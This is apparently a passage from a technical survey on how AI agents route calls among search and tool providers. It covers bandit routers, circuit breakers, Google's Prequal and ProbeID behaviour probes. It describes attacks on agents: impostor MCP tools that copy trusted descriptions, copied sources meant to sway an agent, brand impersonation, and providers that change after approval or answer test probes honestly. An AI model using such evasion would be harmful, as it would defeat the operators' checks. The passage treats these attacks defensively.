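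The checks miss many news articles that share a source, because reporters who work from the same press release usually add their own details. The novelty check recognised only 17% of such articles. Software also shouldn't accept a claim merely because two groups support it. If it catches each copy with probability 0.92, an attacker who posts ten copies has a 1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57% chance of getting at least one past it, and that copy then looks like a second origin. The method also can't detect two outlets that agree on a lie without copying each other.

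Even after perfect deduplication, the ferry example would still have one source on each side, and the agent would need the sources' track records to decide between them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) estimates how reliable each source is and gives more reliable sources a larger vote. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses reliability earlier, when it ranks the search results. In an invented example that multiplies relevance by reliability, a page with a relevance of 0.9 from a source rated 0.4 scores 0.36, and ranks below a page with a relevance of 0.7 from a source rated 0.8, which scores 0.56.

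If agents give more weight to sources with a good record, impersonators have a reason to imitate trusted names. Khan and colleagues found that models often favor a brand's web address or social media handle as much as the brand itself, provided that the address or handle resembles the brand's name. They warn that impersonators could exploit this, though they did not test a real imitation. Song and colleagues came close to such a test when they swapped labels, because products were selected more often under the name of a shop that had never offered them.

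A famous name doesn't always make a claim more believable, however. When Metales and colleagues attributed identical false reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News, acceptance fell from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because three rival newsrooms rarely publish the same text. When the reports were worded differently, the names made no significant difference. Falsely using a famous name may therefore do more to get an item chosen from a list than to make a claim believable.

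A model that reads only a page's text cannot tell a real harbour authority from an imitation, so the software around the model should tie each source's track record to the web domain that delivered the page and ignore the name displayed on it. An imitation on a new domain then starts with no track record, though an intruder who takes over the real site inherits that site's good track record.

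## How can an agent learn which provider is best while using it?

An agent can learn how well each provider performs without making extra test calls, by using the requests that users are already making. A router sends each call to one provider, records the result, and uses it in the next choice. Many routers record only whether a call failed and how long it took.

### Cooldowns, fallbacks and circuit breakers

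Commercial routers often rely on the priority lists, fallbacks and cooldowns described earlier. *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, suggests handing over to a person as the last fallback. How well a priority list works depends on its order. In Chu and colleagues' simulated test with ten providers, the answer score of a router with a priority list and cooldowns varied by 0.605, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on how the operator had ranked the providers.

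Under the default settings in *Router*, the documentation for LiteLLM's open-source router, a single failed call puts a provider on a 60-second cooldown. This rule is strict enough that a healthy provider would often be out of use. If a provider fails 5% of its calls and receives 20 calls a minute, the chance of at least one failure in a minute is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A circuit breaker is more patient. It has three states:

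1. **Normal:** Calls go through, and the software counts failures.
2. **Blocked:** Once failures pass a threshold, the software stops sending calls. AWS gives the examples of 50% errors within 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row.
3. **Testing:** After a pause, such as 30 seconds, the software lets some calls through. Under Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, a set number of successes in a row restores normal service, and a single failure blocks the provider again.

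The number of failures in a row that should trip a circuit breaker depends on how often a healthy provider fails. Suppose a healthy provider drops 5% of its calls at random, a broken one fails every time, and the odds that the provider has just broken are about 1 to 1,000. Each failure multiplies those odds by 1 / 0.05 = 20, which gives 0.02 after one failure, 0.4 after two and 8 after three. A breakdown therefore becomes more likely than bad luck only after the third failure. Counting consecutive failures is a slower way to catch a provider that fails half of its calls, since five in a row take 62 calls on average, so the breaker also needs a rule about the error rate.

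The router can also check for failing providers before users' requests reach them. LiteLLM's *Health Check Driven Routing* describes a background program that contacts every provider at set intervals and removes those that return errors. If every provider fails, the router ignores the checks and keeps sending requests.

None of these rules would catch a silent failure such as A's outdated ferry timetable. LiteLLM's built-in strategies choose by fixed weights, rate limits, current load, delay or price, not by the quality of the answers, though an operator can write a custom strategy. Choosing by delay could favour a provider that returns useless pages quickly. LiteLLM doesn't apply these strategies to search tools and instead picks at random among the services that share a name.

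### How much do live search services differ?

Picking a service at random can lose right answers even when the services have similar overall accuracy. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, gave the same GPT-5.4 agent 100 difficult questions with each of three live services. It answered 25 correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. But it got only 10 questions right whichever service it used, 12 with exactly two of the services and 22 with just one. A router that picked a successful service whenever there was one would have scored 44.

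The evidence the agent saw also differed by provider. Brave's result lists, which contain more text, had enough information to answer 30 of the questions before the agent opened any page, compared with 16 for each of the others. Among the results that supported the right answer, half of Tavily's were first in their list, compared with 13% for Brave and Firecrawl.

The score of 44 is an upper limit because it requires hindsight. Part of the gain is probably luck, since the agent tried each question only once per service. Three attempts with a single service might also have solved more than 26.

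An older experiment, in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025), found a clearer winner. With Tavily, an agent solved 64.24% of the tasks in GAIA, a test for general assistants. The same agent solved 58.18% with Exa and 56.96% with Brave. The paper attributes much of Tavily's lead to a short answer that a language model writes for each query from all the results. Selvam and Ghosh switched that answer off, which may be why Tavily had no lead in their test.

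Services that work equally well for one job may not do so for another. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) must search without seeing pages published after a cutoff date. Its developers found Brave's date filter quite reliable, but rejected five other services after a brief trial because of poor date filters, missing page text or price. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, gives every model the same search service because the choice of service strongly affects the results.

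### An average plus a bonus for uncertainty

Learning which of these services to call is a bandit problem, and Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, describe a widely used method for it called upper confidence bounds (UCB). In its usual form, each provider i gets the score

score(i) = average(i) + β × √(ln t / n(i)),

where average(i) is the average quality of its past answers, n(i) is the number of calls it has received, t is the number of calls to all providers, and β sets the size of the bonus. The router calls the provider with the highest score. The bonus is large for a provider with few calls and shrinks as its calls accumulate.

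This helps when the best provider happens to perform badly on its first few calls, as A did in the earlier example. Suppose the router has made 100 calls and β is 0.5.

| Provider | Right answers | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 1.06 |
| B | 60 of 75 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| C | 7 of 13 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.84 |

The router calls A next, although B has the higher average. If A's answer is wrong, A still scores 0.99 and the router calls it again. If A really is right 90% of the time, its average will soon overtake B's. The standard guarantees for UCB assume that each provider's results come from a fixed probability distribution, so they don't apply to providers that adapt to the router, which a later section covers.

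A contextual bandit also takes the request into account when choosing a provider. Suppose half of the requests are about timetables and half are about news. Provider A gets 95% of timetable questions and 60% of news questions right, while provider B gets 70% and 90%. Plain UCB would settle on B because it gets 80% right overall, compared with 77.5% for A. Sending timetable questions to A and news questions to B would get 92.5% right.

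A common contextual method, LinUCB, describes each request by a list of numbers x and calculates for each provider

estimate = θ · x and bonus = α × √(xᵀ A⁻¹ x).

The agent fits the weights θ to the provider's past results and adds each request the provider handles to the matrix A. The bonus is therefore small for requests that resemble earlier ones. If x recorded only the type of question, the bonus in a common set-up would be α / √(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier questions of that type sent to the provider.

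Real questions are harder to sort by which service answers them best. When Chu and colleagues compared Tavily, Brave and DuckDuckGo on 200 questions, many were ties, and each service's wins were spread across all kinds of questions. Choosing the best service for each question with hindsight, within a time limit, raised the answer score by 11.8% and cut the cost by 37.5% compared with the best single service. A contextual router can capture only the part of that gain it can predict from the question.

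### How much of the past should a router forget?

A long record makes an average precise but slow to change. Suppose a tool has given 950 right answers in 1,000 calls and then drops to 50%, while a rival stays at 80%. After m further calls, its expected lifetime average is

(950 + 0.5m) / (1,000 + m),

which falls below 0.80 only once m exceeds 500. By then, staying with the tool has cost about 150 right answers. If the router counts only the tool's last 100 calls, the expected average after m calls at the lower quality is

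[0.95 × (100 − m) + 0.5m] / 100.

This falls below 0.80 at the 34th call, after a loss of about ten right answers.

| Calls counted | Calls until the expected average is below 80% | Typical error of an average near 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Last 20 | 7 | 8.9 points |
| Last 100 | 34 | 4.0 points |
| Last 300 | 101 | 2.3 points |
| All | 501 | 1.0 point |

The last column shows the drawback of forgetting old results. If one provider is right 82% of the time and another 80%, the worse one will have the higher average about a third of the time over 100 calls each, and about one time in eight over 1,000 calls each. An agent therefore does better with a long window when providers are stable and nearly equal, and with a short one when they often change a lot.

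A router with a sliding window also has to retry the providers it has dropped. *Ballad* (2026) uses a version of UCB to choose among language models. This version counts only the last W rounds and gives an infinite score to any model it hasn't called in that time, which forces a new call. The router can then detect when a provider has recovered. But the window covers calls to all providers, so a provider that gets a tenth of the traffic will have only about ten results in a window of 100 rounds.

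An agent can also give old results gradually less weight instead of dropping each one all at once. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) multiplies the weight of past results by 0.997 at each step, so a result from 333 steps ago counts about 37% as much as a new one, and a result from 1,000 steps ago about 5% as much. In the example above, if the agent called the failing tool at every step, the tool's expected average would fall below 80% after about 130 calls.

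Taberner-Miller tested this router on three language models. She lowered the scores of one, Mistral-Large, by about 18% to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, but left its prices and responses otherwise normal, so a circuit breaker would not have detected the fault. With a moderate budget, the router cut Mistral's share of requests from 71% to 50% during the 608 requests with the fault, and raised it only to 54% in the 608 requests after Mistral's quality returned. Mistral probably kept half of the traffic because the cheap Llama model scored only 0.793 on average and Gemini cost about 28 times as much as Mistral.

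Forgetting can reduce a router's precision and increase its spending, because a router that becomes less certain tries expensive models again. At normal prices and with the tightest budget, the router spent 2.62 times its limit with forgetting and 1.07 times without it. A controller that raised the penalty on price whenever spending exceeded the limit brought spending down to 1.01 times the limit. The experiment ran on a stored table of scores, so it doesn't show how well the router would work in live use, when scores may be late or missing.

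### Weighing quality against delay

A router also has to decide how much delay a better answer is worth. The obvious method is a weighted sum of speed and quality. *NetMCP* (Li, Du and Huang, 2025) chooses MCP servers by combining network performance with how closely a server's description matches the request. This avoids slow and unavailable servers, but C would still raise its score by falsely promising official ferry timetables.

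Chu and colleagues object to weighted sums even when the router measures quality directly. A typical sum is

additive score = αu − (1 − α)τ̃,

where u is quality from 0 to 1, τ̃ is delay on the same scale, and α is the weight on quality. With α = 0.4, a nearly useless provider with u = 0.10 and no delay scores 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. A much better one with u = 0.65 and the maximum delay scores 0.4 × 0.65 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.34, so the router picks the useless one.

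Their own router, LQM-ContextRoute, uses a ratio instead:

value = u / (1 + τ / L).

Here τ is the delay and L is a reference delay, set to 1.5 seconds. A call counts as one unit of service time plus τ / L units of delay, so the value is the quality earned per unit of time. If the better provider's delay is L, it scores 0.65 / 2 = 0.325 and beats the fast one, which scores 0.10. It stays ahead until its delay reaches 5.5 times L, or 8.25 seconds.

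The router handles each request in four steps.

1. It turns the request into a list of numbers and estimates the quality u of each provider's answer with LinUCB, using a sliding window of past results.
2. It divides each estimate by 1 + τ / L and adds the LinUCB bonus. For providers whose estimated quality is below the best one's, it reduces the bonus by dividing it by 1 plus the gap.
3. It calls the provider with the highest total, measures the delay, and updates that provider's moving average: new average = (1 − ρ) × old average + ρ × latest delay. A larger ρ makes the average react faster.
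4. A small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, judges the response in about 64 milliseconds on average. The router uses this score to update the quality model of that provider only.

Speed can still make up for worse answers under this ratio. A provider with a quality of 0.6 and no delay scores 0.6, while one with a quality of 0.9 and a delay of L scores only 0.45. Most people would gladly wait another second and a half for a better answer about a ferry time. Chu and colleagues state their aim as the highest quality with an average delay of at most L. Always calling the better provider would meet that limit, but the ratio gives the faster one a higher score. A provider with zero quality always scores zero, however fast it is.

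Chu and colleagues prove that for every weight α there are two providers that the sum ranks wrongly by quality and the ratio ranks correctly. The sum can also rank providers correctly when the ratio doesn't. With α = 0.9, it gives the two providers in the last example 0.54 and 0.71 and picks the better one. Raising α above about 0.65 would also have corrected the sum's ranking in the example with 0.10 and 0.65. The choice of weight or reference delay can therefore matter as much as the choice between a sum and a ratio.

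### What LQM-ContextRoute gained

The experiments covered six groups of equivalent providers. Chu and colleagues collected the providers' answers in advance and simulated four patterns of delay: one provider becomes overloaded and recovers, the overload moves from provider to provider, delays rise in random bursts, and delays drift slowly. Each router handled 200 requests in each of 50 runs.

The baselines included fixed choices, taking turns, cooldowns and several learning routers. The two most relevant here are SW-UCB, a sliding-window UCB router that ignores what the request is about, and ContextRoute, a contextual router without the ratio. Scores in the table run from 0 to 100. Depending on the group, they measure correct answers, word overlap with the right answer, or how high the relevant documents rank.

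| Group of providers | LQM-ContextRoute's score | Lead over SW-UCB | Lead over ContextRoute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three web search services | 58.3 | +2.18 | +0.85 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions), very unequal providers | 60.1 | +17.54 | +4.1 to +5.1 in three load patterns |
| StrategyQA, less unequal providers | 62.4 | +3.47 | +2.76 |
| Three sizes of language model | 35.3 | +8.89 | +4.64 |
| SciFact, three document retrievers | 71.1 | +2.91 | −0.46 |
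| NFCorpus, three document retrievers | 29.4 | +3.22 | −0.52 |

The gain of almost 18 points comes from a group with one very inaccurate provider, a search-based service that answered 12.3% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Random guessing would get about half right, so an operator could have excluded this service after a short trial. The weight on quality also explains much of the gap. When Chu and colleagues tried several weights, an additive contextual router with α = 0.9 came within 0.84 points of LQM-ContextRoute on these questions and within 0.28 points on web search. The ratio's practical advantage may be that it needs less tuning, since changing L from 0.75 to 3 seconds moved the web search score by at most 0.29 points.

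In the two groups where LQM-ContextRoute trailed ContextRoute, the problem seems to have been its quality model rather than its ratio. A version that kept the ratio but ignored the request's content did slightly better in both groups. Under a sudden overload on SciFact, the full router's average delay was 102 milliseconds, compared with 260 for ContextRoute.

Always calling the best StrategyQA provider gave more correct answers than any learning router, with accuracy of about 63% to 66%, compared with 58% to 63% for LQM-ContextRoute. But it averaged 1.24 seconds per call and met the 1.5-second limit only 70% of the time, while LQM-ContextRoute averaged 0.65 seconds and met the limit 90% of the time. In the web search tests, LQM-ContextRoute beat SW-UCB by 4.42 points on the 106 questions where the services differed most, but was half a point behind on the 85 where the services were equally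 good.

The simulated delays may overstate the ratio's advantage. Chu and colleagues describe DuckDuckGo as the fast but weak service, yet in their live measurements it was the slowest, averaging 2.2 to 2.8 seconds. When they replayed the measured delays, LQM-ContextRoute's lead over SW-UCB almost vanished (58.23 to 58.09). The delays also did not depend on how many calls the router sent to each service, whereas a real service may slow down as a router sends it more calls (a later section covers this).

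Ordinary fallback did better than learning in one test of LQM-ContextRoute, in which Brave stopped working halfway through. When the agent could switch to the other service automatically, always starting with Brave scored 40.0 and LQM-ContextRoute scored 30.4. Without that fallback, always starting with Brave scored 13.4 and LQM-ContextRoute scored 25.4. When an outage is obvious to the agent, a good first choice and a working fallback can be enough.

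Detecting silent failures depends entirely on the judge. Chu and colleagues tested the judge with ContextRoute on only two services, Brave and DuckDuckGo. A router trained on the small judge's scores achieved 88% to 98% of the answer score it reached with a 30-billion-parameter judge. In the worst case, using the small judge lowered the answer score by 6.5 points, more than LQM-ContextRoute's lead over SW-UCB on web search. Judges of either size might still miss outdated information, such as last winter's ferry timetable.

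## What can test requests reveal about a tool?

A router that learns only from users' requests discovers a fault after somebody has received a bad answer. Two kinds of test request, or probe, can expose the fault earlier. A load probe measures how busy a provider is, and its result can be out of date within a second. A behaviour probe checks what the provider returns for a given input. Its result stays valid for longer but is weak evidence about other inputs. If provider A gives the right time for Saturday's ferry, it may still give the wrong time for Sunday's.

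### How Google probes for load

*Load is not what you should balance* (Wydrowski, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) describes Prequal, a load balancer that Google uses for YouTube and other large services. Prequal chooses among replicas, which are copies of one program on different machines. Replicas are strictly equivalent tools, but they differ in speed because other programs on the same machines use varying amounts of computing power.

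The older system tried to keep all replicas equally busy, based on averages of their recent processor use. Suppose 100 replicas are each guaranteed 40% of a machine, and other programs use the remaining 60% on two of the machines. If demand rises to 44% per replica, 98 replicas can use idle capacity on their machines but the other two can't, so about 2% of requests may slow down. Averages also hide short bursts. The replicas behind YouTube's homepage stayed within their limits in every one-minute average, but one-second readings showed bursts of about twice the limit.

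Prequal works in five steps.

1. Each incoming request triggers a few probes to randomly chosen replicas. In the usual mode their replies serve later requests, so the current request doesn't have to wait.
2. Each replica reports its requests in flight, meaning those it has received but not finished, and an estimated latency. The estimate is the median time of recent requests that arrived when the replica had about as many in flight as it has now.
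3. The balancer keeps up to 16 replies. It labels a reply "hot" if its number of requests in flight is high compared with other recent replies, for instance in the top quarter, and "cold" otherwise.
4. It sends the request to the cold replica with the lowest estimated latency. If all the replies are hot, it chooses the replica with the fewest requests in flight.
5. It discards replies that are too old or that it has used too often. If fewer than two are left, it picks a replica at random.

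Suppose three replicas report 4, 6 and 15 requests in flight, with estimated latencies of 80, 60 and 40 milliseconds, and the balancer counts any replica with more than 10 as hot. It chooses the replica with 6, the faster of the two that aren't hot. The replica with 15 has the lowest estimated latency, but that estimate comes from requests it has already finished, and its 15 unfinished requests suggest that delays are coming.

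Random probing also makes it less likely that many balancers will send requests to the same replica at once, a problem that a later section covers.

### How quickly load readings go stale

In Google's controlled tests, a reply expired after one second. The balancer also removed replies at a steady rate, alternating between the oldest and the worst. Without this, it would keep using up the good replies until only the busiest replicas were left. The number of times it may use each reply is

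uses = (1 + d) / [(1 − s/n) × p − r], or 1 if that is larger,

where s is the maximum number of stored replies, n the number of replicas, p the number of probes per request, r the number of replies removed per request, and d a setting for how fast the store fills. With s = 16, n = 100, d = 1 and r = 0.25, the balancer uses each reply once if it sends four probes per request, about 3.4 times if it sends one, and almost 12 times if it sends one for every two requests. In a test with these settings, performance held steady down to about one probe per request and became clearly worse below that.

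Another test compared Prequal with a rule from Microsoft's YARP software, which polls every replica at fixed intervals for its number of requests in flight. When YARP's rule polled each replica every half second, the balancer received about as many readings as with Prequal, but delays were longer. Wydrowski and colleagues attribute the longer delays to outdated readings.

When Google switched part of the YouTube homepage's traffic to Prequal, the delay of the slowest requests fell by 40% to 50%. The highest numbers of requests in flight dropped from about 225 to 50, peak memory use fell by 10% to 20%, and errors from overloaded replicas almost disappeared. This version sent five probes per request and waited for the replies, which increased the number of messages sixfold, but the gains outweighed the extra traffic. In a controlled test with demand at 174% of the guaranteed capacity, the older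 system returned errors for more than a quarter of requests, while Prequal returned none.

A balancer can save probes by remembering idle servers. Hellemans and Van Houdt (2020), in *Performance Analysis of Load Balancing Policies with Memory*, analyse a system that probes k random servers, uses one idle server and saves the names of the others for the next jobs. It probes again only when it has no names left. If each server is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average number of probes per job is

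1 / (1 − ρ + ρᵏ/k).

With k = 4, this is 1.9 probes when servers are busy half of the time and 3.8 when they are busy 90% of the time, so remembering saves little when the system is crowded. The calculation also assumes a very large number of identical servers that receive all their work from one balancer. A public search service has other customers, who could fill an idle server before the router uses it.

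More basically, an agent's router would struggle to copy Prequal because outside search companies don't normally report how many requests they have in flight. The router could count its own unfinished calls, but a rule based on that count did badly in Google's tests, because a replica with no work from one balancer may have plenty from others. A provider that did report its load could also understate it to attract business. Google's own replicas sometimes understate their load for a good reason, dividing the reported figure by ten when they already have the needed data in memory.

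For providers that run language models, the number of requests in flight is a weaker signal of load. *SkyWalker* (2025) points out that a replica may handle many small requests or only a few large ones, and that nobody can predict the length of an answer. It recommends using pending requests instead.

A load probe also doesn't check whether a replica's responses are correct. A faulty replica that instantly returns errors has few requests in flight and low latency, so it receives more and more traffic. Wydrowski and colleagues call this effect sinkholing. Prequal includes safeguards that react to errors, but they would not catch a replica that returns wrong results without reporting an error.

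### Comparing answers with a trusted record

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a tool's behaviour by comparing responses. The check is meant for cases where the description is no help, because an impostor has copied a trusted tool's description word for word or a tool has changed since somebody approved it.

1. **Record:** When the operator approves a tool, the software generates test inputs from its input format, including extreme values and missing optional fields. It stores these inputs with the tool's responses, up to 512 pairs in the main agent experiment.
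2. **Sample:** Before the agent uses the tool, the software secretly draws some of the stored inputs at random and sends them to every candidate.
3. **Clean:** It removes fields that normally change from call to call, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the remaining fields in a standard order.
4. **Compare:** It gives each response a distance from the stored one, between 0 and 1, and averages these distances for each candidate. If one of four fields differs, the distance is 0.25.
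5. **Decide:** It chooses the candidate with the smallest average distance. It abstains if even that distance is too large, or if the runner-up is almost as close.

The check measures whether a tool's answers have stayed the same, but for some tools the correct answers change. Suppose the operator records the ferry searches in January. In June, B returns the correct summer timetable and fails the check, while A still returns the winter timetable and passes. The method therefore suits a unit converter much better than a timetable search. To check a timetable search, the operator would have to keep updating the record or ask only about facts that don't change.

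Cleaning can also remove useful evidence. ProbeID's cleaning ignores any field named `date`, even though that field might be the only sign that a timetable is out of date. In one test with four impostors, turning the cleaning off raised the share of correct choices from 95.2% to 97.4%, because some impostors differed from the real tool only in the ignored fields.

### How many probes are enough?

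The number of probes depends on the margin, γ. This is the gap between the average distance of the closest wrong candidate and that of the genuine tool, measured over all possible probes. With N candidates and an acceptable error probability δ, the candidate with the smallest distance is the right one with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of probes per candidate, m, satisfies

m > (2 / γ²) × ln(2N / δ).

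The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of random measurements is likely to be from the true mean. For one candidate, the chance that the measured average is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). For N candidates, the chance that at least one average is off by that much is at most 2Ne^(−2mε²). The ranking is right if every average is off by less than half the margin, γ/2. Setting ε = γ/2 and requiring the resulting bound, 2Ne^(−mγ²/2), to be below δ gives the condition.

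With 10 candidates and an error probability of 0.05, ln(2 × 10 / 0.05) = ln 400 ≈ 5.99. A margin of 0.5 then requires m > 8 × 5.99 ≈ 47.9, or 48 probes per candidate and 480 calls in all. A margin of 0.1 requires m > 200 × 5.99 ≈ 1,198.3, or 1,199 probes per candidate and almost 12,000 calls. A margin one-fifth as large therefore needs about 25 times as many probes. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 has a much smaller effect on the probes needed per candidate, raising them only from 48 to 67 at a margin of 0.5.

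These numbers guarantee the right choice only if ProbeID has to choose. Because it can abstain, it needs about four times as many probes (192 in the first example) to guarantee that it will pick the right tool. The proof also assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates and that the software draws the probes at random. Nobody knows the margin in advance, since it depends on an impostor that the operator hasn't seen yet.

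The margin can depend heavily on how responses are compared. Suppose a tool returns a list of 50 departure times and an impostor always changes one of them. With ProbeID's distance, the margin is 1/50 = 0.02, and the condition requires 29,958 probes per candidate. An equality check, which scores any difference as 1, has a margin of 1 and requires only 12 probes per candidate.

But the equality check works badly when the genuine tool's responses vary. Chen and colleagues randomly altered about a fifth of the values in all responses, including the genuine tool's. With four impostors, the equality check was then right in 64.1% of cases, compared with 92.7% for ProbeID's distance. A statistical test that compares the two sets of responses as a whole did best, at 94.9%.

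### What the checks caught

The main benchmark uses stored responses from real online services. It groups each genuine tool with up to eight impostors that have the same description but return altered values or leave out a field. With eight impostors and at most 12 probes, ProbeID chose correctly in 95.6% of cases. Three methods that choose by description were right in 11.1% of cases, the same as random guessing among nine tools.

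That gap comes from the design of the test, since no method can tell identical descriptions apart. ProbeID had no advantage over other methods that read the responses, which is the more informative comparison. In a similar test on stored responses, simple equality checks did exactly as well, and checking only the type and length of each response was almost as good. The impostors in this benchmark were evidently easy to catch. With so few probes, ProbeID also had no guarantee of being right. When Chen and colleagues applied thresholds based on the theory, it reached a decision in only 69 of the 450 cases, all correctly.

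In a more realistic experiment, the researchers added the check to a working agent that ran on the open model Qwen2.5-32B. The agent attempted 16 tasks using servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical formulas and scientific computing. The researchers replaced these servers with impostors that had the same names, and later repeated every call on the genuine server to find which values were wrong. They counted a task as tainted if the agent received at least one wrong value.

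| Check before use | Wrong values received | Tainted tasks | Probe calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| ProbeID's distance, up to 32 probes | 35 | 13 of 16 | 8,398 |
| ProbeID's distance, up to 512 probes | 20 | 9 of 16 | 126,428 |
| Equality, up to 32 probes | 22 | 8 of 16 | 8,412 |

With up to 512 probes, ProbeID refused 102 of the agent's calls to impostors and none when the servers were genuine. The equality check did about as well with a fifteenth of the probes, because these tools give the same answer every time and an impostor often changed only one of several fields. The two methods differed by one tainted task, which is too small a difference to rank them.

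Every task counted as a success by the benchmark's own score, with and without impostors, so an operator who relied on that score would have seen no reason to check the tools.

### Faults that no probe reaches

Most of the wrong values that got past ProbeID came from two tools, and more probes would not have helped with either. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent has stored under a name. The generated probes used names with no stored matrix, so the genuine tool and the impostor both returned a not-found message. The other tool converts several quantities at once. The software could generate only seven different probes for it, and none used a conversion that the impostor had changed.

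Even a probe that can reach a fault may miss it by chance. If a fault affects a share f of inputs, m random probes all miss it with probability (1 − f)ᵐ. A fault on 1% of inputs escapes 32 probes with probability 0.99³² ≈ 72%. To detect it with 95% probability, the operator needs

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

or 299 probes. The same formula applies to an impostor that copies the genuine tool on 99% of inputs. The probes have to be secret, because a provider that knows them can answer those correctly and nothing else (the next section covers providers that recognise probes).

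This calculation assumes that one mismatch proves a fault, but ProbeID normally allows a few. With 512 probes and a tool that should match its record exactly, it accepts an average distance of up to 0.06. A fault on 5% of inputs can raise the average by only about 0.05, so it can go undetected. In a separate test on 22 tools running locally, ProbeID missed such a fault on 14 of them. After seeing these results, Chen and colleagues added a stricter rule, which caught the fault on all 14 but also rejected every legitimate update they tried that changed a tool's answers.

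Random probes can miss a fault that affects many of the requests users make. Suppose C has wrong times for one popular island, which accounts for 0.1% of all possible ferry questions but 10% of the questions that users ask. Thirty-two probes drawn at random from all possible questions have a 3% chance of exposing the fault, compared with 97% for 32 probes drawn from questions like the users' own. An operator should therefore base probes on past requests where possible, after removing private details.

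Other limits remain however well the probes cover the inputs:

- **The record may be false.** If an intruder had already altered the tool when the operator approved it, ProbeID will accept the altered tool and may reject a repaired one.
- **The tool may have a memory.** Chen and colleagues tested a counter that adds to its total on every call. The genuine counter no longer matched its own record, so ProbeID abstained every time. It worked once each test started with a fresh copy of the server, which an outside provider may not offer.
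- **The probe may do something.** A probe to a payment service could charge a card, so the operator needs a test version that moves no money, and has to trust that the real one behaves the same way.
- **The harm may be invisible.** A tool that secretly passes on the user's messages but returns the right answer has a distance of zero.

### How long does a behaviour check stay valid?

Chen and colleagues also followed 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers for eleven weeks. They kept each server at the same version and repeated the same probes eleven times. The responses of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation.

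Three of the seven were weather tools that returned new data, as expected. Another three changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions of their servers. Those servers used an outside software library whose version was not fixed, and a different version of the library worded its error messages differently. The seventh tool recommends pages from Amazon's technical documentation. The distance between its new and original responses rose from 0.10 after a day to the maximum of 1.00 by day 55. The researchers could not identify the cause, and two other tools on the same server didn't change.

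These results show that a tool's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same. They are not evidence of malice, and the sample is too small to give a rate for MCP servers in general. When Chen and colleagues applied an equality check with up to 32 probes to the final responses, it flagged three of the seven changes. Three of the four it missed had one recorded probe each.

Larger surveys suggest that many servers don't last long enough for slow changes to matter. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the share of remote MCP servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over twelve weeks, and that developers had changed or withdrawn 54.6% of the servers' original tools by the latest version. *Exposed by Design* (2026) scanned servers on the open internet and found that 193 of 464 were unreachable three days later, possibly because their owners start many of them only for a single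 job. An availability check detects these losses, but a replacement server needs a new behaviour check.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked descriptions in an MCP registry for 89 days and found that operators would miss too many changes by rechecking the tools that have changed most often in the past. The paper recommends tying each approval to the exact text of the description and checking all the tools at regular intervals. Neither step would reveal a change in a tool's behaviour if its description stayed the same.

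### When is a probe worth its price?

A load probe uses almost no resources, and a reply takes well under a millisecond within a Google data centre. A behaviour probe is a full call to the tool, so it uses as many resources and takes as long as a user's request. ProbeID's complete check took 0.66 seconds for tools on the same machine and about 4.2 minutes for a remote weather service.

The full check in the agent experiment used about 500 test requests per tool. If each request costs half a cent and a wrong answer costs a user 50 cents, checking one tool would cost €2.50, as much as five wrong answers. That is too much for a single ferry search, but the check could be worthwhile before a large payment, or once a day for a tool that thousands of people use.

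A router can also spread its probes out. Suppose it sends one probe for every K user requests, the probes resemble those requests, and it stops using the provider at the first wrong answer to a probe. If a fault affects a share f of requests, the router needs 1/f probes on average to find it. Users make K/f requests in that time, and a share f of them go wrong, so

average number of wrong answers before detection = (K / f) × f = K.

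The frequency of the fault cancels out, because a rare fault takes longer to find but spoils answers less often. The table applies this to 100,000 requests, during which one new fault appears and affects 1% of requests. The last row assumes that users report the fault after 30,000 requests.

| Requests per probe | Cost of probes | Wrong answers | Cost of wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
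| 10 | €50 | 10 | €5 | €55 |
| 32 | €16 | 32 | €16 | €32 |
| 100 | €5 | 100 | €50 | €55 |
| No probes | €0 | 300 | €150 | €150 |

If a probe costs c, a wrong answer costs L and a new fault appears on average once every R requests, the total cost is lowest at K = √(cR / L). Here, K = √(0.005 × 100,000 / 0.5) ≈ 32. The calculation leaves out the work of preparing probes with known answers and the cost of dropping a good provider because a recorded answer is out of date.

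Probing is much less worthwhile for a single user. Somebody who makes only 100 searches while the same fault lasts can expect one wrong answer, which would cost 50 cents. A hundred probes would also cost 50 cents and would miss the fault 37% of the time.

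## What if a provider behaves well only when tested?

An operator can use probes to judge how a provider handles users' requests only if the provider answers both in the same way. A provider can make probes misleading by changing the tool after somebody has tested and approved it, the "rug pull" mentioned at the start. It can also recognise test requests and handle them more carefully than ordinary ones, or cheat on a small random share of all calls so that most checks find nothing wrong.

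### One added line in an email tool

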